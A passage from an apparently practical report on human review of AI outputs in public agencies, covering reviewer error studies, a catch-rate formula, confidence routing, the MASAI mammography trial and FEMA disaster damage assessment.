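- They caught about 77 percent of figures that were in the table but belonged to another year or category.
- They caught 31 percent of figures that broke the rules for what counted.

Participants had even more trouble with one of the correct figures, which only 21 percent accepted. To recognise it as correct, they had to know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

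The same kinds of error can occur with a building application. The tool may write 5.3 metres instead of 3.5, or report the rear setback (the distance a building must keep from a boundary) as the side setback. A reviewer with the plan open will probably notice these mistakes. But if the tool uses a distance measured from the kerb when the code requires one measured from the property line, the reviewer will find that number on the plan and may well approve it. A trained plans examiner is probably better at catching this error than an online worker, so an agency with few examiners should have them check how the tool applied the rules and have someone else check that it copied the figures correctly.

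Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to click "incorrect". The abstract emphasises that the extra work led people to reject fewer figures and miss more errors. It omits that they also rejected fewer correct figures and were slightly more accurate overall, at 68 percent against 66. The difference in accuracy disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. A permit office might accept more missed errors in return for fewer false corrections, but an agency looking for cracks in bridges should not, because missing a crack is far worse than rechecking sound steel.

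Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The association held after controlling for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. But attitudes can't be assigned at random, so sceptics may also differ in ways the survey did not measure. Even if an agency can't reasonably hire reviewers for their opinions of AI, it can avoid giving the review to the team that campaigned to buy the tool.

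For half of the participants the first three suggestions were all wrong, and for the other half they were all right, yet the two groups did about equally well on the remaining seven. This suggests that first impressions matter little over ten tables, but an agency can't infer much from it about a reviewer who has watched the tool get things right for six months. Half of the participants could also win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 in pay, if they finished in the top tenth, but this did not improve their accuracy. The bonus may have been too small, but trying harder also would not help participants who didn't know the relevant accounting rule.

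Nobody in the experiment checked the tables without an AI suggestion, so some of the misses may have happened because the task was hard, not because the AI's answer influenced people.

### How a wrong answer pulls people halfway

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compared people who saw an AI system's rating before giving their own judgement with people who saw it afterwards. The participants, 150 laypeople in Spain, rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low in three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed clearly to guilt or innocence. The AI system was fictitious, and its rating was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

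In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66.2 percent of those who judged before seeing it were correct, compared with 36.8 percent of those who saw it first. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63.2 percent of those who saw its rating first judged both correctly, compared with 35.1 percent of those who judged unaided. Showing reviewers the tool's answer therefore helps them on the cases it gets right, which are most cases if the tool is good, but hurts them on the cases it gets wrong, which are the ones they are there to catch.

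When the 150 participants could confirm or change the wrong rating, 58 changed it to the right answer, 67 changed it to "medium", which neither the AI nor the witnesses supported, and 25 confirmed it. A manager who counted every change as a successful review would overestimate how many reviewers had done their job, because five in six changed the rating but more than half of those changes were wrong. In damage assessment, a checker might similarly change a model's label from "destroyed" to "major damage" when the photograph shows minor damage. The log would show an override even though the new label was also wrong.

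Judging before seeing the wrong rating protected people only temporarily. Once they saw it, the share with the right answer fell from 66.2 to 43.2 percent, which was not reliably better than the 34.2 percent in the group that did not judge first. An agency that asks reviewers for their own judgement first should therefore record that judgement as well as the final decision.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who had seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 28 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 18 for those who had not. Most people in both groups still leaned towards innocence, so the AI's wrong rating did not outweigh clear evidence.

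### When a person makes the result worse

An agency that adds a human reviewer to an AI tool wants the two together to do better than the tool alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person made the final decision, as in human review.

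The results are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One of the pooled studies shows both patterns, with the same screen design, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI:

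| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the tool. Participants were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the experiments varied so much that their averages predict little about any one agency. Still, it gives an agency reason to measure, before designing a review, how well its own staff do on the same cases without the tool. Veteran inspectors rating bridge decks may resemble the bird-watchers, while office staff borrowed after a flood to judge roofs from the air may be closer to the people reading hotel reviews.

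Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, published in October 2026, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone) looked only at generative AI, such as language models. They used AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers from 420 papers. The pattern was the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, so the figures do not directly measure how well people catch errors.

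The 2026 analysis also suggests that people and AI perform better together when they handle different parts of a task than when both work on all of it. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too, but it fits what Beck and colleagues found about kinds of error. A language model could find the setback on the plan, and the examiner could decide whether it meets the code, without a verdict from the model for her to approve. The evidence on explanations is less settled. They made no significant difference in the 2024 results, but in the newer experiments people gained more from AI that explained its output.

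Adding a human reviewer can also make people more willing to use a tool but make its results worse. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American school students ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. Participants could use an estimate from an algorithm or from another person, and they knew the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it.

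Participants who had to submit the algorithm's estimates unchanged chose to use the algorithm 66 percent of the time. The option to adjust the estimates raised that share by 7 percentage points, and participants also felt more confident in their answers, but their average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. That increase is small, and an agency should worry more about which estimates people adjusted. They adjusted 60 percent of the estimates with the largest errors and 64 percent of the others, and they made smaller changes when adjusting the worst ones.

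The participants adjusted nearly two thirds of all estimates, so they were probably not careless. But they had only the nine facts that the algorithm had used. The largest errors would have been for students who did surprisingly well or badly, and nothing in the profiles would have shown which students these were. A water engineer reviewing a burst prediction is in the same position if she sees only the pipe's age, material and soil type, and the model has already used all three.

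### Why people miss rare errors

Even a competent reviewer with good information will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, which became widely known through experiments by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in 2005. When untrained people search pictures for something that appears in a tenth of them or fewer, they can miss 40 percent or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. For professionals, the same paper cites miss rates as high as 30 percent among radiologists and 95 percent among baggage screeners, although rarity may not explain all of those misses.

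Research on airport X-ray screening suggests what can go wrong when people check AI output. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments that compared, for example, targets in 2 percent of images with targets in 50 percent. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer of the objects in each image and decided sooner that it contained no target. They also became less willing to report a target, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed more targets. This differs from the failing attention that Bainbridge described. Searchers learn that there is almost never a target and adjust how they search, which is reasonable for any one image but makes them more likely to miss the rare target.

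A reviewer is looking for the tool's mistakes. In the invented sewer example, these were common among the flagged segments and very rare among the unflagged ones. The same engineer should therefore be far better at clearing false alarms than at finding missed defects, even though her skill and the videos are the same. An agency that measures her only on the flagged segments will overestimate how well she would do on the rest.

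The effect also means a reviewer may catch a smaller share of errors after the vendor improves the tool. Fewer errors may get through, but review will contribute less to that reduction. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment saw wrong figures more than half the time, so staff who check a good extraction tool might catch an even smaller share of errors than those participants did.

Wolfe and colleagues later tested seven ways to reduce missed targets, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only one increased detection. It added short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. Participants in these experiments looked for objects in pictures, which resembles searching a sewer video for cracks. People who check text may plausibly behave the same way, but that is a guess.

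### Screeners who caught wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a tool's errors comes from real work at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether to investigate calls about possible abuse or neglect. Starting in August 2016, they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the system marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to override the mark.

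The county later discovered that database queries had returned zeros instead of real values, which made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

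This was not a randomised experiment, and most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the tool would have shown with the right inputs, regardless of whether it was right about what later happened to the child. Even so, these were trained staff making decisions with serious consequences, while most of the contrary evidence comes from students and online workers playing a role for an hour or less.

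The staff had an advantage over the students in Zurich because they knew what the caller had said, information the tool lacked, and could open the family's records. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the study, points out that when the tool had miscalculated a family's history with child welfare, the correct information was still in the data systems. If the tool had counted no earlier reports but the file contained six, a worker who opened the file could see that the score was too low without knowing anything about the algorithm.

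De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest why studies of reviewers seem to contradict each other. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks with an answer that someone could know at the time, such as diagnosing a fault, and algorithm aversion mostly in predictions about the future. Several of the experiments above fit this pattern. People departed freely from predictions about teachers, job applicants and school students, but accepted many wrong figures when they checked documents. An infrastructure agency could therefore have both problems, with staff who accept damage labels too easily and depart from the ranking of water mains too often. The hotline staff were also working with a prediction, though, and they departed from it in the right cases.

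### When a reviewer adds accuracy

Four conditions help explain why review worked in some of these studies and failed in others. No study tested all four together, so an agency can use them to question a planned review but not to calculate its effect.

The reviewer should have information that the tool lacked, as the hotline staff did but the students in Zurich did not. For a water main, this might be a repair crew's note that the last two clamps had failed. A reviewer can sometimes manage without extra information if she sees more in the same material, as the participants who identified birds evidently did. In either case, she needs a way to be right when the tool is wrong. A damage checker looking at the same photograph as the model may have one if she knows that a blue tarpaulin on a roof usually covers damage.

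A reviewer should be able to check the output on the day. She can quickly verify "Side setback 3.5 metres, sheet 4", but to verify "Complies with the code" she has to redo the analysis. She cannot verify a ranking of pipes by burst risk on the day. Beck and colleagues' results also show that having the source on the screen is not enough if the tool misapplied a rule.

Errors should not be too rare among the cases a reviewer sees. The experiments don't establish a safe minimum, but people miss many targets even when 10 percent of cases contain one, and an agency may hope its tool is wrong less often than that. The agency should estimate the error rate separately for flagged and unflagged cases, because the two rates can differ by a factor of several hundred.

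Finally, the reviewer should be good at the task, and preferably better than the tool. Seniority is a poor guide, because an engineer with thirty years' experience of bridges may never have judged a roof from a drone photograph. The simplest test is to give reviewers and the tool the same cases, without showing reviewers the tool's answers, and compare both sets of answers with the best available record of the truth. The agency should repeat the test, since skills can fade once the tool does most of the assessments.

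Two of these conditions become harder to meet as tools improve, because errors become rarer and fewer staff can outperform the tool. A utility can do little about either change, but it can still give the engineer the repair crew's notes.

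## Working out what a review step adds and where to put it

A reviewer corrects some of the tool's errors and adds some of her own. An agency can estimate both effects by simple multiplication before it sets up a review. The answer is often to review fewer cases and spend longer on each.

### The basic formula

Let N be the number of cases and e the share of them that the tool gets wrong. The reviewer has a catch rate of d and a false correction rate of f. The tool makes N × e errors, and she leaves a share 1 − d of them in place. It gets N × (1 − e) cases right, and she spoils a share f of those. Adding the two gives:

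Errors left = N[e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f]

Without review there would be N × e errors, so review helps only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f, which means the reviewer has to fix more wrong answers than she creates. The table applies the formula to 10,000 cases, using invented figures.

| e | d | f | Errors before review | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
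| 5% | 60% | 1% | 500 | 200 | 95 | 295 |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 500 | 400 | 95 | 495 |
| 1% | 40% | 1% | 100 | 60 | 99 | 159 |

The reviewer in the second row checks 10,000 cases and reduces the number of errors by a net five. The reviewer in the third row catches twice as large a share of errors but makes the results worse, because her tool is right 99 times in 100. She has 9,900 chances to change a right answer to a wrong one and only 100 chances to correct an error.

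Rearranging the condition shows that review reduces errors only if e is greater than f / (d + f). For the third reviewer, this break-even point is 2.4 percent. If she wrongly changed only 0.2 percent of right outputs, it would drop to 0.5 percent, and the 100 errors would fall to 80 instead of rising to 159. An agency with an accurate tool may therefore gain more by preventing false corrections than by raising the catch rate. It could ask the reviewer to cite her evidence before she changes anything, although the extra effort may also lower her catch rate, as it did in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

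The formula treats every output as either right or wrong, so replacing one wrong label with another does not count as catching the error. It also assumes that d and f stay the same across all cases. People catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, so the agency should measure both on its own queue, for example with seeded errors and blind re-review.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

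Counting errors treats them all as equally serious, which is seldom true in infrastructure. The review in the invented sewer example is excellent by the basic formula because it cut errors from 51 to 14. The reviewer cleared 40 false alarms but also dismissed 3 real defects.

Now suppose, again with invented figures, that a needless excavation costs $5,000 and a missed defect costs $100,000 on average, counting the few that end in a collapse. The review saved $200,000 in digging and added $300,000 in expected damage, before anyone paid the reviewer. The general calculation is:

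Value of review = (misses caught − misses added) × cost of a miss + (false alarms cleared − false alarms added) × cost of a false alarm − cost of the reviewers' time

Few utilities know what a missed defect costs, but they can estimate the break-even point. A review that avoids 40 needless excavations but causes three defects to be missed is worthwhile only if a missed defect costs less than about 13 needless excavations. An engineer may be able to judge whether it does, even if she can't put a price on a collapse.

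The utility can also use the ratio to find a better procedure. It could require a second engineer to agree before anyone clears a flag, which would add 43 checks. If the second engineer is as good as the first and their mistakes are independent, the two together would still clear about 33 false alarms and miss half a defect on average instead of three. At the prices above, the review would then be worth roughly $113,000 before wages. In practice, engineers tend to misjudge the same blurred footage, so the gain would be smaller.

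### Spending a fixed number of hours

We have treated the catch rate as fixed so far, but it depends on how long the reviewer has for each case. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases with a 5 percent error rate, an agency with 150 staff hours would have 54 seconds per case if it reviewed them all.

For some work, 54 seconds is enough. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, reports that a radiologist needs 30 to 60 seconds to read a screening mammogram. A permit reviewer may need 54 seconds to open the file and find the right drawing. Suppose rushing cuts her catch rate to 25 percent while her false correction rate stays at 1 percent. She misses 375 of the 500 errors and introduces 95 through false corrections, so 470 remain. Each error in that net reduction of 30 takes five hours of staff time.

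Confidence routing sends a case to a person only when the AI's score for its own output falls below a set threshold. Suppose that the agency reviews the least confident 20 percent, which is 2,000 cases at four and a half minutes each. Suppose also that those cases hold 70 percent of the errors, and that with more time the reviewer catches 60 percent of the ones she sees. The remaining errors come from three places:

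- 150 are in the 8,000 cases that nobody reviews.
- 140 are in the 2,000 reviewed cases, where she misses them.
- About 17 are right answers that she spoils.

That makes about 307 errors, compared with 470 for the same 150 hours. Giving all 10,000 cases four and a half minutes each would leave 295 errors but take 750 hours.

Leaving the 8,000 cases unread would result in fewer errors than having the hurried reviewer glance at them. Only 1.9 percent of those outputs are wrong, which is below her break-even point of 3.8 percent, so she would fix about 38 errors and add about 78. Routing also raises the error rate in the queue she does read from 5 percent to 17.5 percent, which should help her notice errors.

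### When the confidence score misleads

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the routed cases hold 70 percent of the errors. For every ten percentage points below that, about 30 more errors remain. If the routed fifth holds a fifth of the errors, the score selects cases no better than a random draw, and 459 errors remain. If it holds 5 percent of them, review leaves the agency slightly worse off than no review.

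Some errors will always come with a high confidence score. A damage model may give a high score to its label for a photograph filed under the wrong address, or for a kind of damage that wasn't in its training data. In the example, 150 errors have high scores, and even a perfect reviewer would miss them because they are never routed for review.

Small technical choices can also determine whether a score tracks correctness at all. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. She set the model up in eight reasonable ways, for instance with or without worked examples. Accuracy hardly varied, from 68.2 to 70.3 percent. But when she flagged for review every output with a score below 0.99, the share flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 percent across the eight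 setups.

With the default set-up, the rule flagged 36 percent of the outputs. The labels it did not flag were 83.6 percent accurate, compared with 69.6 percent overall, so the flagged cases held about two thirds of the errors. That is close to the share in the invented example, but the agency would have to review nearly twice as large a portion of its cases to reach those errors. About one in six of the unflagged labels was still wrong.

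When Yorke asked the model to reason step by step before answering, the same rule flagged only 0.9 percent of labels. The remaining labels were 68.7 percent accurate, compared with 68.5 percent overall, so routing made almost no difference. Nearly every score was close to one, even for wrong labels. Yorke warns that her procedure may have read the score before the model gave its final answer, in which case the score did not describe that answer. An agency could easily make the same mistake, and the only sign would be a short review queue.

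No one reviewed the flagged outputs in this experiment, so it did not measure what share of errors reviewers would catch. "Wrong" means only that a label differed from the human coders' choice. For example, the coders labelled a question about a women's refuge in financial trouble as law and crime, while three of the eight set-ups chose social welfare, which is also a reasonable label.

An agency might instead run the tool in several ways and review the cases where the answers differ, but this would miss errors that every version makes, and versions of one model are likely to share errors. Yorke's eight set-ups gave differing labels to 291 questions. For another 191, they all agreed on a label that the human coders had not chosen, and those questions account for slightly more than half of the default set-up's errors.

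Before an agency relies on a score, it should take several hundred cases with known answers, sort them by score, and count how many of the errors fall among the low-scoring cases its reviewers would have time to check. It should repeat this test whenever the vendor updates the model or someone rewrites the prompt. Wrong outputs need to tend to score lower than right ones, but the score doesn't have to be a true probability. The scores also need some spread, because if 95 percent of outputs share the top score, no threshold can pick out the lowest fifth.

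The agency should consider the consequences of an error as well as confidence when choosing which decisions to review. A bridge rating with a 3 percent chance of being wrong may need review before a footpath rating with a 20 percent chance. If the agency can put even rough numbers on the consequences, it can multiply each decision's chance of error by the harm an error would cause, then send the decisions with the highest scores to review.

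### A randomised trial of AI triage

Breast cancer screening provides the best randomised evidence that AI can decide how much human reading a case gets. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022 to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

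In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up 7.2 percent of the total. The radiologists could see the score. For the higher scores, the software also marked suspicious areas, and the researchers told the radiologists to read each image without the marks before switching them on.

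This is similar to confidence routing, which picks out cases where the tool's confidence is low, but here the software sent cases for a second reading because it rated cancer as likely.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
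| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. They did not simply follow the software. The researchers had told them to call back every woman in roughly the top 1 percent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive, and they called back only 38.9 percent of that group.

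The last row shows the trial's main result, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. They are the closest available measure of the cancers screening missed, although some of these tumours would not have been visible at the time.

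Before the trial, the researchers decided to count the AI procedure as no worse if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20 percent. They narrowly did, since the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The Lancet's press release, which ecancer carried as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), announced a 12 percent reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, which was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without.

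The number of missed cancers has not yet fallen by as much as detection has risen. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm, so results from later rounds will matter. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, the kind most likely to lead to needless treatment.

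In the MASAI trial, software replaced a second reading, and at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Most infrastructure agencies want software to replace the first reading, which MASAI did not test. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found one cancer for every 14 mammograms with the top score but only one for every 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7. The trial did not measure what would happen if no radiologist read the low-scoring mammograms, though the low cancer rate makes skipping them tempting.

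The trial also tested several things at once. Radiologists in the AI group saw the AI's scores and marks as well as working under the new division of work, and the marks may explain more of the extra cancers found than the triage does. The trial took place in one country, with one AI product, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced readers. Sweden also has a cancer registry that reveals many missed cancers within two years, while a utility may wait decades to learn that it misgraded a pipe.

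Better software will not necessarily fix the most important misses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. The figure for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, stayed at about 45 percent. A water utility that tests a risk score only on defects its inspectors have recorded could similarly measure an improvement that does not extend to the defects they miss.

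Triage can also work well without speeding up the outcome, if the delay lies elsewhere. *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, from the research centre at University College London Hospitals, reports on a trial with 93,326 X-rays at five hospitals. Using AI to move suspicious X-rays up the queue made no significant difference to the median time to diagnosis, which was 44 days in one group and 46 in the other. The lead investigator said the bottleneck was in the steps after the reading, such as the scan and the clinic appointment. Similarly, a roads authority that ranks damaged bridges in an hour gains little if its engineers need three weeks to visit them.

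England began a larger breast screening trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Six places to put a person

Where a programme uses AI can matter as much as how good the AI is. The GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, compared several arrangements in one programme. As an extra reader, the AI helped find more cancers but raised the workload by 6 percent and the number of women called back by 11.3 percent. In an arrangement where the AI took over the second reading for some cases, the workload fell by 44 percent and the programme missed one cancer that routine double reading had found.

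An agency has a similar choice about where to put the human reviewer. The six usual places differ mainly in which errors the reviewer never sees.

| Review point | Errors it can catch | Errors it cannot catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking inputs | Wrong addresses, blurred images, missing data | Mistakes the tool makes with good data |
| Judging before seeing the output | Any error the person would not make herself, including missed defects | Errors that she and the tool share |
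| Approving outputs | Errors visible in the output or its source | Anything in cases she never receives |
| Reviewing only adverse or irreversible decisions | Wrongful refusals, needless demolitions | Wrongful approvals, defects the tool passed as sound |
| Sampling afterwards | Patterns of error in any kind of case | Most individual errors, and harm already done |
| Appeal | Errors that the affected person notices and contests | Errors in her favour, or that nobody knows about |

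Checking inputs can prevent many errors with little effort, because one faulty input can spoil hundreds of outputs. At the Allegheny County hotline, a person who looked at the incoming data each morning might have seen the false zeros and stopped the problem before staff had to catch wrong scores one by one. Simple software can do much of this work, for example by rejecting a photograph whose coordinates lie outside the county. A person is more useful for unusual cases, such as a drone flight that covered the right street a week before the storm.

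**Judging first** protects the reviewer from being swayed by the tool's wrong answers, provided the agency keeps her first judgement. It is also the only arrangement in which she routinely looks for defects the tool missed. But she has to do the whole assessment herself, and somebody has to settle the disagreements. Suppose the tool is wrong on 5 percent of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, the person is wrong on 10 percent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 1,400 cases, with the tool wrong in 450 and the person wrong in 950. They will also agree on 50 wrong answers, and more in practice, because a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

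*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of ways to combine readers, lists several studies in which AI replaced one of two independent readers and a third party settled disagreements. Disagreements ranged from 21 percent fewer than before to 305 percent more. In the study with the largest rise, making the AI flag fewer cases reduced the rise to 113 percent. In the London X-ray trial, the AI and the radiologist disagreed on 30 percent of the images, which led to 28,000 expert reviews. When both had missed a cancer, the median wait for a diagnosis was 177 days.

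Another version takes less work. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read scans without seeing the AI's results. Any case above a set AI score went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had picked it. A bridge owner could similarly have inspectors rate bridges as usual and send an engineer only those that the software rates worse than they did. The engineer would learn about possible misses without having to settle every small difference, but she would not hear about bridges that the inspector rated too harshly, which is usually the less dangerous mistake.

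**Approving outputs** is the arrangement the formula describes most directly, but an agency can easily apply it to the wrong N. If the reviewer sees only flagged cases, her catch rate for all other cases is zero.

**Reviewing only adverse or irreversible decisions** focuses reviewers' time on the decisions where a mistake does the most harm, and it is close to what Canada's directive requires at its upper impact levels. A county might let software approve repair grants and have an official examine every proposed refusal. If the software makes 200 wrongful refusals and 300 wrongful approvals, she can catch at most the 200 refusals. Because she can only change refusals to approvals, any wrong change she makes will increase spending. The county may reasonably accept both effects, since leaving a family without a roof does more harm than overpaying grants.

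In inspection, the same rule can direct review to the wrong results. Wrongly rating something "sound" is the dangerous error, and it may be impossible to reverse once the street has collapsed, but a flag looks like the adverse result because it leads to digging and expense. The agency should therefore ask what will happen if each output is wrong, including "no action". Demolishing a flooded house obviously deserves review before anyone acts, and leaving a corroded gas main in the ground for another ten years may deserve it too.

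**Sampling afterwards** is the practical way to find confident errors. Of the 8,000 cases that the routing example left unread, 150 are wrong. A random sample of 200 would contain about four of them, so sampling corrects very few errors directly. But if three of the four come from the same camera, the agency can recheck every image from that camera. The sample has to be random and include cases with high scores, or it will miss the same errors the router missed.

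**Appeals** bring in facts that no one inside the agency has, such as what the owner saw in her crawl space. They depend on people knowing about a decision and having the time and confidence to contest it. The share of appeals that succeed is a poor estimate of the tool's error rate, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Still, a cluster of successful appeals about one neighbourhood or one kind of building is a good reason to reopen similar cases, including those no one appealed.

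These review points can share one budget. In the routing example, the agency could move 20 of its 150 hours from the low-confidence queue to a random sample of the unread cases. Reviewers would have 3.9 minutes for each low-confidence case instead of 4.5, and they could check about 267 unread cases at the original pace, finding perhaps three of the five errors there. They would probably miss a few more errors in the low-confidence queue, but the agency would have some chance of noticing if its confidence score had stopped working.

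## Damage assessment after a disaster

Many people can handle a damage label before a repair grant is awarded. An aircraft or satellite photographs the area, software lays building outlines over the image, a model labels the damage to each building, and emergency managers get a map. Inspectors then visit some of the buildings. Officials decide whether to ask for federal aid and, later, who receives it. Almost any of these people could correct a wrong label, but most look only at buildings that someone has already reported as damaged.

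### Who validates what

FEMA's *Preliminary Damage Assessment Guide* (2025) sets out the official steps in the United States, although the July 2025 text still carries a notice that it is a draft. The usual order is:

1. The local government makes an initial damage assessment, in which it lists the damage and rates it or estimates its cost.
2. The state reviews the list, for example by examining photographs of a sample of the homes and visiting the worst-hit areas.
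3. If the state expects to need help, it asks FEMA for a joint assessment. Teams with at least one federal and one state member then check the reported damage.
4. The governor decides whether to request a disaster declaration, normally within 30 days of the end of the incident. FEMA makes a recommendation and the President decides.

Tribal nations can follow the same steps on their own behalf and have 60 days. In extreme cases FEMA can recommend a declaration without a joint assessment.

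FEMA says it "validates damage, it does not identify damage". Its staff must confirm the damage visually and review documents, but they can do this remotely if local officials send good photographs and records. FEMA may visit the site if the two sides can't resolve a doubt.

State and local governments may use AI to collect information for the initial assessment, the first step in the process. FEMA's two-sentence guidance on this accepts the method without setting any standard of accuracy. Two reviews follow, one by the state and one by the joint team, but both start from a list of reported damage and give priority to the worst-hit places. FEMA encourages local governments to list as much damage as they can, because the state can remove ineligible items later. The process therefore offers more chances to remove a house wrongly listed as damaged than to add a damaged house missing from the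 list.

The FEMA National Advisory Council's *Preliminary Damage Assessment Advisory Panel Final Report* (2024) found that reviewers applied the process inconsistently because training varied between jurisdictions. FEMA often could not load a state's raw data, so states had to submit the same photographs several times. The council also recommended that FEMA explore which assessments its staff could do remotely. Remote assessment would make the process depend more on what photographs can show.

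After a declaration, survivors apply to FEMA for individual aid, and FEMA decides each case. The joint assessment team does not rule on anyone's eligibility, so a "no damage" label doesn't formally prevent an owner from applying. But if many such labels are wrong, the county's count of damaged homes will be too low, and the county may be left out of the declaration. Nobody in an excluded county can get this aid.

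### The drone system at Debby and Helene

The drone system that Manzini and colleagues ran in Florida in 2024 was, as far as they know, the first of its kind used in a real disaster response. They developed it with maps stitched together from drone photographs of ten earlier disasters, on which 130 people had labelled 21,716 buildings. They trained eight models on 17,624 labels from six of the disasters and tested them on the 4,092 from the other four. This test is fairly realistic, because a new hurricane won't be in the training data either.

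The best model had a macro F1 of 0.511 on the unseen disasters. F1 combines precision and recall. For a class such as "destroyed", precision is the share of buildings the model labels "destroyed" that really are destroyed, and recall is the share of destroyed buildings that the model finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the model's "destroyed" labels are right 60 percent of the time and it finds 40 percent of the destroyed buildings, its F1 for that class is 0.48. Macro F1 is the average over all five classes, so a class with fifty buildings counts as much as one with three thousand. A score of 0.511 therefore does not mean that 51 percent of the labels were right. Random labels scored 0.175, and perfect ones would score 1. The model had clearly learned something, but someone should check its labels before they are sent out.

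Nobody did. Of the 415 labels, 222 came from Debby and 193 from Helene, and the research team inspected them all by hand.

Their most useful catch seems to have been a bad input. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions*, describe what happened at Dekle Beach, where the connection was poor and the imagery went out at reduced resolution to save time. Each pixel covered about 25 centimetres of ground, compared with less than 2 in the sharpest imagery from the same storm. The model produced labels anyway. The team judged them invalid and withheld them. When the researchers later ran the model on the full-resolution imagery, 82.6 percent of the buildings got a different label. (The total of 415 appears to include the Dekle Beach buildings, so managers probably received labels for fewer.)

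#### Outlines in the wrong place

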